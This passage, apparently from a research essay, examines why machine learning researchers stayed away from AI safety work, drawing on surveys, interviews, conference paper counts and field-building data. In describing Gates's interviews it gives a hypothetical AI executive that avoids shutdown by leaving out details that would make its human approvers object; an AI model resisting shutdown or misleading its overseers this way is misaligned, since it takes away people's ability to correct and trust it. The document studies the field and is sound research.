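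Professors also multiply the effect of early recruitment by training others. Sadigh left Berkeley for Stanford in 2017 and supervised Erdem Biyik there. He finished his doctorate in 2022, moved to Berkeley to work with Russell and Dragan, and then became a professor at the University of Southern California. Sadigh's and Biyik's profiles both describe research on how robots can interact with people and learn from them, and neither mentions losing control of AI.

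## What machine learning researchers say in surveys and interviews

The people who founded or joined the safety groups at Berkeley, DeepMind and OpenAI were a small fraction of machine learning researchers. Since 2016 several investigators have asked the rest of the field about AI risk, mostly by writing to people with papers at the main ML conferences. Their studies include researchers who never thought of joining a safety group, whose views are missing from recruits' recollections. But all of the studies were done after deep learning had become the dominant approach, and in most of them at least nine in ten of the people invited did not reply.

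### The 2016 survey

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML the year before. They asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, with five answers to choose from, and got 118 responses. They also asked what the most important misunderstandings were, and got 74 responses.

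Grace (2017) reported that most respondents thought concerns about AI risk rested largely on misunderstandings. She sorted their explanations into categories and thought that three of these expressed a single view. On this view, AI looks impressive in a few examples, but those examples are a large part of what it can do, it often fails at slight variations on them, and people have to specify every problem for it very precisely. Even building a machine that could live successfully as a rat seems wildly ambitious, so human-level AI must be extremely far off.

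The question was too broad to show what respondents thought of the early community's argument. As Grace pointed out, "people's concerns" covered both Stuart Russell's worries about badly specified objectives and reporters' worries about "killer sex robots". The question was also only about misunderstandings, so respondents had little reason to mention concerns they shared.

Grace accepted that the researchers probably knew better than she did how far AI had to go. But she suspected that many of them assumed nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, and so concluded that anyone who was worried must expect dangerous AI soon. If she was right, some apparent disputes about the state of AI were really about how early to start preparing.

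### Gates's interviews of 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and took the other five on recommendation. The invitation offered payment and described a study of how AI researchers saw AI and the future of their field. It did not mention AI safety, so it should not have attracted people especially interested in it. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and those who did tended to be sociable people with time to spare or people who wanted the money. Of the 97, 87 were men, 57 worked in the United States and 38 were PhD students.

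The interviews were long enough for a real discussion. Eleven of them took 40 to 60 minutes each, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. Gates asked about the benefits and risks of AI, and whether and when there would be systems able to replace all current human jobs. Gates then put two arguments to each researcher:

- **The alignment argument:** highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive that has to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Its designers would have to turn all of those wishes into mathematics.
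- **The instrumental argument:** such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or limited, and this is dangerous. Suppose the AI executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If it needs their approval for a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever would make them object.

These researchers therefore heard the reasoning that Kruel had left out of his letters in 2011. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point, and of the 91 who responded to the instrumental argument, 55 called that one valid at some point. These counts are generous because they include anyone who ever agreed. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 took both positions in the same conversation. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of the sorting.

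People who rejected the alignment argument gave five main reasons:

- Developers will solve such problems in the normal course of their work.
- Humans are not aligned with one another either, so the danger is no worse than one people already live with.
- Developers will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
- Designers will choose objectives that do not cause the problem.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

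The researchers mostly objected to the instrumental argument by saying that nobody would design the objective that way, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the system. Seventeen thought misuse of AI was a bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

These are objections to the argument itself, unlike the remarks about consciousness that Andrew Ng and others made in 2015. Supporters of the early community had replies to several of them. Yudkowsky, for instance, had already argued in 2013 that good behaviour in tests might not carry over to real use. But a researcher who thinks testing will work disagrees with him about how AI development will go, and friendlier writing would not settle that disagreement.

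Opinions differed by subfield. The table shows the share of people in some of the larger groups who never accepted each argument. The groups are based on the research interests listed on people's websites and Google Scholar profiles, and a person could belong to more than one.

| Subfield | People | Did not accept the alignment argument | Did not accept the instrumental argument |
|---|---|---|---|
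| Natural language processing | 11 | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Safety of current systems, fairness, privacy and similar | 17 | 18% | 29% |

Most of these differences are fragile. When the analysts grouped people by how they described their work in the interview, the share of deep learning researchers who did not accept the alignment argument rose from 35% to 55%, but that group had only about ten people. Computer vision researchers were sceptical under both grouping methods and were also less likely than others to have heard of AI safety. Reinforcement learning researchers were more likely than others to have heard of alignment.

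Overall, 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. The higher figure may overstate how many knew about the early community's concern, since "AI safety" can also mean fairness or the reliability of self-driving cars. Thirty of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of alignment as a field. Six years after "Concrete Problems", then, many ML researchers had not come across the work, rather than having been put off by anyone's style or claims. About half of them found the argument reasonable when someone explained it.

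### Willingness to work on alignment

Gates also asked people, in varying words, "Would you work on AI alignment research?", according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. Fifty-five of the 97 gave some kind of answer. Three already worked on the long-term safety of AI, 13 were potentially interested, and most of the others declined.

Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. The people who declined had other priorities, interests and skills, and felt the problem was not theirs to solve. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems. Others did not feel they were at the forefront of the relevant research.

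Accepting the argument made surprisingly little difference. Fifty people answered both the question about alignment work and the one about the alignment argument. Of those who accepted the argument, 68% declined to work on it, compared with 69% of those who did not accept it. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Opinion of the argument | Answered | Declined | Potentially interested | Already working on it |
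|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the alignment argument | 37 | 25 | 9 | 3 |
| Did not accept it | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Accepted the instrumental argument | 41 | 27 | 11 | 3 |
| Did not accept it | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The comparison is not reliable evidence that persuasion is useless, because Gates chose whom to ask about alignment work. To avoid frustrating people, Gates tended not to ask those who had rejected the arguments or thought that AGI would never happen. As a result, there is no answer from 27 of the 40 people who did not accept the alignment argument, compared with 18 of the 55 who accepted it. The 13 sceptics who answered were probably more open to the subject than the other 27. If everyone without an answer would have declined, 22% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 10% of the rest. Gates also asked the question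 more often in later interviews.

The answers are better evidence that persuasion was not enough. Two-thirds of the people who accepted the argument and answered the question still said no, and they mostly gave reasons related to their own work. This is similar to the polite lack of interest Krueger remembers from conferences around 2016, but it comes from a random sample. Interest was also lower among people who expected AGI later, and nobody who thought it would never happen was interested.

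Five or six months later Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of those 12 had said they might be interested in working on alignment; they had either declined or not answered the question. This may be chance, given the small numbers, but it suggests that stated interest is a poor guide to what people will do.

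### Hobbhahn's conversations

Marius Hobbhahn had a similar experience when he talked informally about AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them PhD students, while he was a master's and then a doctoral student in Tübingen. The conversations ranged from long discussions to brief exchanges at a poster. He kept no systematic record and wanted people to take the subject seriously, so his report is an informed impression rather than a survey.

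Most people were more open than he expected. They listened more if he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what a neural network has learned, than if he began with extinction. They tended to take a paper seriously, even one that had not been peer reviewed, but not a blog post. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was among the papers he found most useful to send. These reactions support the style explanation.

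Even people who agreed that the problem was important and knew how they could contribute rarely changed what they did. Hobbhahn later estimated that fewer than one in ten made a meaningful change. They knew that safety was not an established academic field and worried that they would be unable to publish. Many preferred to describe their existing research as safety research, which he thought was understandable for a PhD student who had to limit risks. They cared most about seeing a way to combine safety with an academic career.

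Hobbhahn also found the conversations easier than a few years before. He thought this was partly because AI had become good enough for people to picture the danger, and partly because safety researchers had learned to explain themselves in academic language. He had also become more experienced and senior, so he could not tell how much each change had contributed.

The professors and postdocs Hobbhahn met were the most dismissive, though he spoke to only a handful. Data from a larger survey, collected by AI Impacts in 2022, gives this some support. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that researchers in that survey with at most five years' experience saw greater risks than more senior ones. Hobbhahn suggested that senior researchers had built their reputations on their current topics, but also that they had seen AI fall short of its promises many times. The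 survey can't show how much of the difference comes from these incentives and how much from a reasonable inference from experience.

### Newer surveys

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind scepticism. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. He took the most common objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, turned them into nine statements, and asked people how far they agreed. The table shows six of them, with average scores from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

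| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
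| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

More than three-quarters of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is weak evidence of a large change since 2013, because agreeing didn't commit respondents to doing anything. Agreement is also compatible with scepticism, since at least a fifth of all respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

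Many respondents did not know basic terms from AI risk research. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, which overstates respondents' ignorance. Those who knew more of these terms tended to be more worried. Field suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

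That may be true, but his evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They knew the terms and were worried, which would produce some correlation even if familiarity had no effect on anyone else. Worried people also have more reason to read about the subject.

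In the largest survey, few researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote to 99,516 people who had written AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk got 3.4% and alignment and control got 4.0%, both below hype at 5.1%.

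O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention the subject gets. It does show that few researchers put extinction first. But someone can believe that AI has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which they see every day. The figure also depends on how the answers were sorted. "Advanced AI", unspecified fears about safety, and loss of human agency were separate categories, and together with existential risk and alignment they add up to 12%. Some of these answers were about other things, and an answer could count in up to three categories, so the true share is probably lower. The person who did most of the sorting acknowledged in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement had shaped the categories.

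In 2023, AI Impacts got a more alarming result by asking for a probability. Half of the researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. The survey had 2,778 participants, about 15% of those invited. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions assume researchers can predict the future, and that they leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. These are fair criticisms of the 5% as a forecast. Still, many researchers think a catastrophe is possible but few make it their main concern, which is fairly consistent with both surveys and helps explain why researchers stayed away from safety.

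These worries are closely tied to beliefs about AGI. About half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were five times as likely to worry most about hype. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Most of these answers predate the progress of 2025 and 2026, and researchers may answer differently now.

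### Which materials researchers liked

If style kept ML researchers away, they should respond better to some presentations of AI risk than to others. In the pilot study that Gates ran with Collin Burns in 2022, 28 conference authors rated eight introductions to the subject. For each one they scored how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was, on scales from 1 to 7. The combined ranking was:

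1. Jacob Steinhardt's series of blog posts, "More Is Different for AI"
2. Gates's own talk about the interviews
3. "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" by Sam Bowman, who works on natural language processing
4. "Frequent arguments about alignment" by John Schulman, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"
5. "Of Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell
6. A talk on current alignment research by Paul Christiano
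7. "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" by Ajeya Cotra
8. A talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith

Second and third place were close, as were fourth and fifth. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in machine learning. In written comments they asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Gates and Burns thought highly of the three pieces that came last, as did many others already worried about AI. Gates and Burns concluded that the community's favourite introductions might not work for ML researchers.

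Readers of the study soon pointed out that the ranking may show that researchers preferred the content of Steinhardt's series, whatever its style. The series is mostly about how AI systems change in kind as they grow. Only part of the last post explains the risk, and the series makes no explicit claim about human extinction, whereas Carlsmith's talk was about extinction throughout. Researchers could rate the series highly because it said little they disagreed with, and then go back to their work unaffected. Gates agreed that the pieces differed in content as well as presentation.

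Gates's talk is a partial answer to the objection, because it came second even though it was entirely about alignment and existential risk and Gates was not an AI researcher. But it also reported what other ML researchers thought, which may have appealed to this audience, and the participants knew that Gates was running the survey. Another reader suspected that the authors' standing mattered most, since people may call an argument deep when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it comes from a stranger. Gates agreed that this was probably important.

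In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who are committed to making AI safe for other reasons, and may create resistance among people who reject predictions of existential catastrophe. They base this on a review of published research, in which they found a great deal of safety work on current systems. Such a review can show that researchers do this work without accepting the argument about extinction, but it can't show how many researchers that argument drove away.

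Field's survey included a randomised test. He assigned each participant one of four readings:

- Russell's essay, the same one that Gates and Burns had used
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about several new technologies
- a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"
- a WIRED article about blocking the misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk

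Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell the most convincing, but their opinions hardly changed after any of the readings. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each reading, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. The readings again differed in content, style and author.

A better experiment would vary one thing at a time. Investigators could write four texts of equal length. Two would argue that AI systems may cause accidents, and two that people may lose control of AI altogether. One text of each pair would read like an ML paper, with definitions and experiments, and the other like a philosophical essay with thought experiments. The claims and the reasoning within each pair would have to be the same. Each researcher would get one text at random and then have a chance to act, for example by registering for a workshop or asking for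 a list of research problems. With invented figures, the share who act might look like this:

| Text | If style matters most | If content matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, as an ML paper | 30% | 30% |
| Accidents, as a philosophical essay | 15% | 28% |
| Loss of control, as an ML paper | 28% | 12% |
| Loss of control, as a philosophical essay | 13% | 10% |

Investigators could also test the effect of an author's standing by putting a well-known ML researcher's name on half of the copies and an unknown name on the rest, provided they had the well-known researcher's permission and told participants afterwards.

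The experiment would have to be much larger than the pilot. Investigators would need about 290 readers for each style, or 580 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who act. At Field's response rate, that means inviting almost 6,000 people. They should also ask again after six months, since people often don't follow through on what they say in a survey. Even then, the result would apply to researchers who have used modern chatbots, and someone working in 2012 might have reacted differently to the same text.

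### The reasons, sorted

Taken together, the studies contain stated reasons of all four kinds:

| Explanation | What researchers say | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The writing is too philosophical, speculative or alarmist, and too little of it comes from ML researchers | Gates and Burns, Hobbhahn |
| Content | Designers will choose safe objectives, testing and oversight will catch failures, AI is only a tool, misuse is more dangerous | Gates, Field |
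| Timing | Current AI is nowhere near general, AGI is very far off or will never come, today's systems show no sign of the danger | Grace, Gates, Field |
| Incentives | I have other priorities and skills, I have to publish, I know of no suitable problem | Gates, Hobbhahn |

Some reasons fit in more than one row. A researcher who calls an argument speculative may dislike how it is written, think it is false, or want evidence that AI systems could not yet provide. A lack of suitable problems discourages people whose careers depend on publishing, but it also results from the community's choice to write essays instead of research agendas for ML.

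The reasons researchers gave depended heavily on the question, so counting them would not show which explanation matters most. Researchers cited content when Gates asked about arguments, career and interest when Gates asked whether they would do the work, and style when Gates and Burns asked them to rate essays. None of the investigators asked the same people to weigh content, career, interest and style against one another. Nor did they ask how people had first heard of AI risk and whether the source had put them off, which would be the most direct question about the early community.

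Researchers' needs also depend on where they work. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers a 2021 survey of people already interested in AI safety. Academics more often asked for reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry more often asked for jobs, internships and fellowships. Since then, access to the most advanced models has become another obstacle. Krueger told Transformer that many academics feel they have to work in industry to study these models, and that their work can seem less relevant without access.

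### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

People do not always know why they avoid a subject, and they may prefer a respectable reason to an embarrassing one. A researcher whose grant is for something else may tell an interviewer that the argument for AI risk is wrong. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers the danger extremely high, lists motives that researchers might not volunteer. They may fear that talk of risk will endanger their funding, bring regulation or damage the reputation of AI. They may also have seen so many pictures of the Terminator that they associate AI risk with Hollywood. These motives are plausible, but Yampolskiy does not measure how common they are. Sceptics could draw up a similar list for safety researchers, whose funding and status depend on the danger being real.

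Gates's results give some reason to doubt that objections to the argument kept people from the work. If they had, those who accepted the argument should have been much more willing to do it. This is hard to judge because the choice of people to ask was uneven, but even among the 37 who accepted the alignment argument and gave an answer, 25 declined. Disbelief cannot fully explain those refusals, though some people may have agreed with the argument out of politeness to an interviewer who was paying them.

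Comparisons between researchers in industry and universities do not clearly show that self-interest shapes their views on AI risk. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI, as one would expect if salaries affected opinions. But in the AI Impacts data for 2022, academics were more concerned about existential risk in general, while people in industry were more concerned that humans would be unable to control advanced AI.

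Readers can sometimes compare a researcher's stated reason with what happened later, as with Bengio's 2016 remarks about the limits of AI. Anonymous surveys of researchers rarely allow this, because the investigators question respondents only once.

The most practical test is to give researchers what they say they lack and see whether they join. The non-profit Arkose did something close to this between December 2023 and June 2025, in calls averaging 37 minutes with 311 experienced ML professionals. Its staff explained the risks, suggested research related to each person's expertise, and pointed out jobs and funding. Of the 52% who gave feedback straight afterwards, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of all participants.

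However, only 2.3% of the people Arkose wrote to responded, so those who booked a call were probably interested already. They also gave their ratings just after a friendly conversation, before they had time to change jobs or start a project. When a reader asked how many had later changed careers or published relevant research, Arkose replied that protecting participants' privacy made it hard to share specific cases. Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not find funding.

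## What career paths and publication counts show

Publications and careers show what researchers did about safety work, beyond what they said in surveys. In 2019 the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted a total of nine papers on AI safety. In 2026 ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999. Knowing when the increase came and who wrote the papers can help test the reasons researchers gave for staying away.

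### Safety papers at the main conferences

These figures come from a 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers the three conferences had accepted from 2019 onwards. It excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
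| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences grew a great deal, but that explains little of the increase. If safety had kept its 2019 share, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024. Researchers submit papers months before a conference, so many of the 2024 papers probably began in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT.

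A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of every paper and classified it as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The borders between these classes are fuzzy, and different instructions would have given a different total. But random mistakes can't account for the trend. The model labelled only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so it wrongly gave that label to at most 0.3% of that year's papers. The same error rate would produce only about 40 false safety labels in 2026.

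Relabelling of existing work is harder to rule out, and it probably accounts for some of the increase. Marius Hobbhahn had met academics who preferred to describe their existing research as safety research, and an abstract alone doesn't show whether the work is new. The data also start three years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so they can't show what happened immediately after that paper. They do show that safety was still a tiny subject at these conferences in 2019.

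Nearly three-quarters of the 2,328 safety papers fall under four topics. There are 657 papers on interpretability, which is work on explaining what happens inside a model, and 457 on training models to behave as intended. Another 298 are about resistance to hostile inputs, and 286 are about red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A company that sells a chatbot has commercial reasons to want most of this work. The topics closest to the early community's argument are much smaller. Agent foundations has 27 papers, scheming and deception by AI systems has 34, and control, which means limiting the damage from a system that may be working against its developers, has nine.

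### Papers from outside the safety organisations

The classification project also searched the full text of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgement. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available.

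| | 2019 | 2026 | Growth | Average time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a tracked organisation or funder | 5 | 150 | 30-fold | 17 months |
| Papers without one | 4 | 804 | 201-fold | 11 months |

Papers without a tracked organisation or funder made up 85% of the increase. The 201-fold growth figure is unreliable because it starts from a base of four papers, and moving one paper from one group to the other would change it to 161-fold or 268-fold. The later years are a better guide. About a third of the safety papers from 2019 to 2025 had a tracked connection, but only 16% did in 2026. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, and 45 papers from 2026 were unavailable. Correcting for both would raise the 2026 figure to only about 21%, even if all 45 papers had a tracked connection.

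Safety organisations therefore did not hire, train or pay most of the people behind the new papers, at least not in a way the papers acknowledge. These people seem to have taken up the subject in ordinary university and company posts. Safety organisations may still have influenced them. A student could have chosen the topic after reading "Concrete Problems", or could be using the method for learning from human preferences that Christiano, Leike and their colleagues published in 2017, without acknowledging the influence. The figures also count papers rather than people, and one productive laboratory can write dozens.

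Among the tracked organisations, the training programme MATS led the most papers, with 48. Mila, the Montreal institute that grew out of Bengio's work, led 46, though the compilers counted its papers more generously than those of the companies. Google DeepMind led 42 and had at least one author on 107. Open Philanthropy was the philanthropic funder acknowledged most often, in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten.

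Wider counts also suggest that most of the growth happened far from the early community. *AI safety*, a set of statistics from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, uses a very broad definition that includes fairness and explainability. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of English-language articles meeting that definition grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. Carnegie Mellon University published the most, followed by Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

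### The years before 2019

Earlier studies cover some of the period that the conference data miss. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched academic databases for work published between 1985 and 2019 and found a marked increase from 2015. Interpretability accounted for most of the increase, and the main reason for the growth was near-term uses in areas such as medicine, transport and robotics. Reward hacking and ways of interrupting a system safely, which matter more for the long term, got much less attention.

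The search included a lot of ordinary machine learning. "Fuzzy systems", an older approach to imprecise reasoning, was a keyword on 929 of the articles, and the journal with the most articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Many of the articles' authors had probably never heard of MIRI.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on the narrower topic of value alignment and found a similar date, with publication beginning in earnest around 2015. If both studies are right, "Concrete Problems" cannot have started the increase, because it came out in June 2016. Bostrom's book and the Future of Life Institute's open letter and grants are better candidates. But a search for "value alignment" will miss earlier work on the same problem under another name.

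Counting papers by researchers' motives gives a very different picture from counting them by subject. Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI safety bibliographic database*, collected research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They left out papers that researchers would probably have written even if nobody had worried about such systems. They still found 92 technical papers for 2019, ten times as many as the conference classification, because they included journals, other conferences and manuscripts not yet peer-reviewed. Seventy-three of the 92 came from organisations with a declared interest in safety. That share is high partly because Riedel and Deibel asked those organisations for lists of papers and had no efficient way to find unaffiliated authors.

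In the comments, a reader who was evidently Jacob Steinhardt objected to this bias. The database included a robustness paper that Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote with co-authors at DeepMind, but left out another of his papers from the same year that had four times as many citations and no DeepMind co-author. One of the compilers replied that such papers were borderline because he thought they would have appeared without any concern about transformative AI. Steinhardt disagreed, and said most of the papers from DeepMind and the Berkeley center would fail the same test.

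Hendrycks cared about AI risk and later ran the Center for AI Safety, so leaving out his work would undercount the field's recruits. But other people were writing similar papers on robustness for reasons unrelated to AI risk, and including all of them would overcount. Any estimate of how many ML researchers joined the field depends on which of these papers are counted. For 2019, that choice can change the total from a handful of papers to thousands.

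The broad counts had already reached the thousands by then. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with annual output more than quadrupling. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with an especially large jump in 2023. Safety made up about 2% of all AI research in both periods. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, all three areas were growing but were still a tiny fraction of AI research. The summary adds that some of the reward learning work concerned robots and had nothing to do with deep learning.

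### Organisations and staff

The number of people employed to work on AI safety grew later than these broad publication counts. A 2025 estimate puts it at about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. The same analyst's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. On this estimate, growth was fairly slow from 2010 until about 2020 and then sped up. The technical list has 70 entries, and their founding dates show the same pattern:

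| Founded | Technical organisations and research groups |
|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 5 |
| 2016 | 5 |
| 2017–2019 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021–2022 | 24 |
| 2023–2025 | 30 |

Readers pointed out several weaknesses. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical safety staff at about 18, where the list has 10. He also noted that the list leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, so it measures employment at organisations that use the safety label. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge reported an overcount: the non-technical list includes 25 people from the centre, but perhaps a quarter of them work on anything relevant to advanced AI. One technical organisation also appears twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

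The figures for the early years are the least reliable. The list gives only one staff number for each organisation, and the graph of past employment seems to apply that number to every year since the founding date. That would give DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, about six years before it had much of a safety team. The list also dates Krueger's research group to 2016, when he was still a PhD student. The number of technical workers before 2016 was probably well below the 50 or so that the list implies, so growth after that was faster than the graph shows.

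The founding dates are more reliable. Twenty-four of the 70 entries date from 2021 and 2022, so the boom in safety organisations began before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. GPT-3, which persuaded Aaronson that safety research had become possible, was already available. People who had worried about AI risk for years founded Anthropic, Redwood Research and MATS in 2021.

### The early community as a recruiter

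Most people in these organisations seem to have come through the early community or its offshoots. In 2022 an interviewer asked eleven AI safety researchers how they had entered the field. All knew the rationalist community around LessWrong or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Most were active in at least one. Three said Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been especially important in their decision, and three said the same of material from 80,000 Hours.

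Two of the eleven are the kind of recruit the early community is supposed to have put off, but neither needed to see the argument for AI risk in a NeurIPS paper before joining. Alex Turner was already doing a PhD in artificial intelligence when he read *Superintelligence* in 2017, a year after reading Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He changed his research topic and supervisor to work on safety. Ondrej Bajgar became interested in AI through a popular article based partly on Bostrom's work. He then did machine learning research at IBM, went to the large AI conferences, and came to feel that the field was moving quickly while few people thought about the long-term effects. He joined the Future of Humanity Institute.

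Eleven people are a small, non-random sample. In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed a larger group of 217 people who were working on, or interested in, problems that affect the long-term future, including AI risk. Rose, who ran the survey, reports that the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the most important influences, alongside the Future of Humanity Institute, 80,000 Hours and student groups. LessWrong ranked slightly lower.

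The survey also contains some evidence that the rationalists put people off. Respondents more often had negative feelings about organisations and writings associated with the rationalists than about others, and more often said that these had harmed them. As Rose acknowledges, the survey could not include anyone whom the ideas or the people had driven away completely, so the negative responses probably understate the problem. Open Philanthropy also chose whom to invite, largely from people its advisers already knew, so respondents almost had to be familiar with this network to take part.

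The median respondent first came across these ideas in 2015, at age 20. The early community was therefore good at reaching undergraduates, who had yet to choose a field, but it seems to have been much less successful with established researchers. Recruits that young take years to appear in publication counts. A student who read LessWrong in 2012 might have started a doctorate in 2015 and published a first conference paper in 2017 or later. Some of the growth after "Concrete Problems" must therefore be a delayed result of the older writing, so simply comparing the years before and after 2016 would overstate the paper's effect.

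Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, repeated the survey in 2023. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, both surveys included employees of AI companies and asked people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. *Building the field of AI safety* reports that over 60% of several hundred people in the field named a specific project meant to bring people in, such as a course or a fellowship. It attributes some of the field's growth to advanced language models but argues that the field would have grown much less without such projects. That is plausible for the people surveyed. But the funder was partly evaluating its own grants, and its surveys would have reached few of the people who wrote the 804 papers with no tracked connection.

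*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, so most had joined since early 2022. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and testing what models can do, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work of the kind MIRI used to do. Berg and colleagues found almost all of them by posting on LessWrong. The forum was therefore still a meeting place for the field in 2024, although its users' taste in research had moved towards experiments. The survey doesn't measure what share of all alignment researchers use LessWrong.

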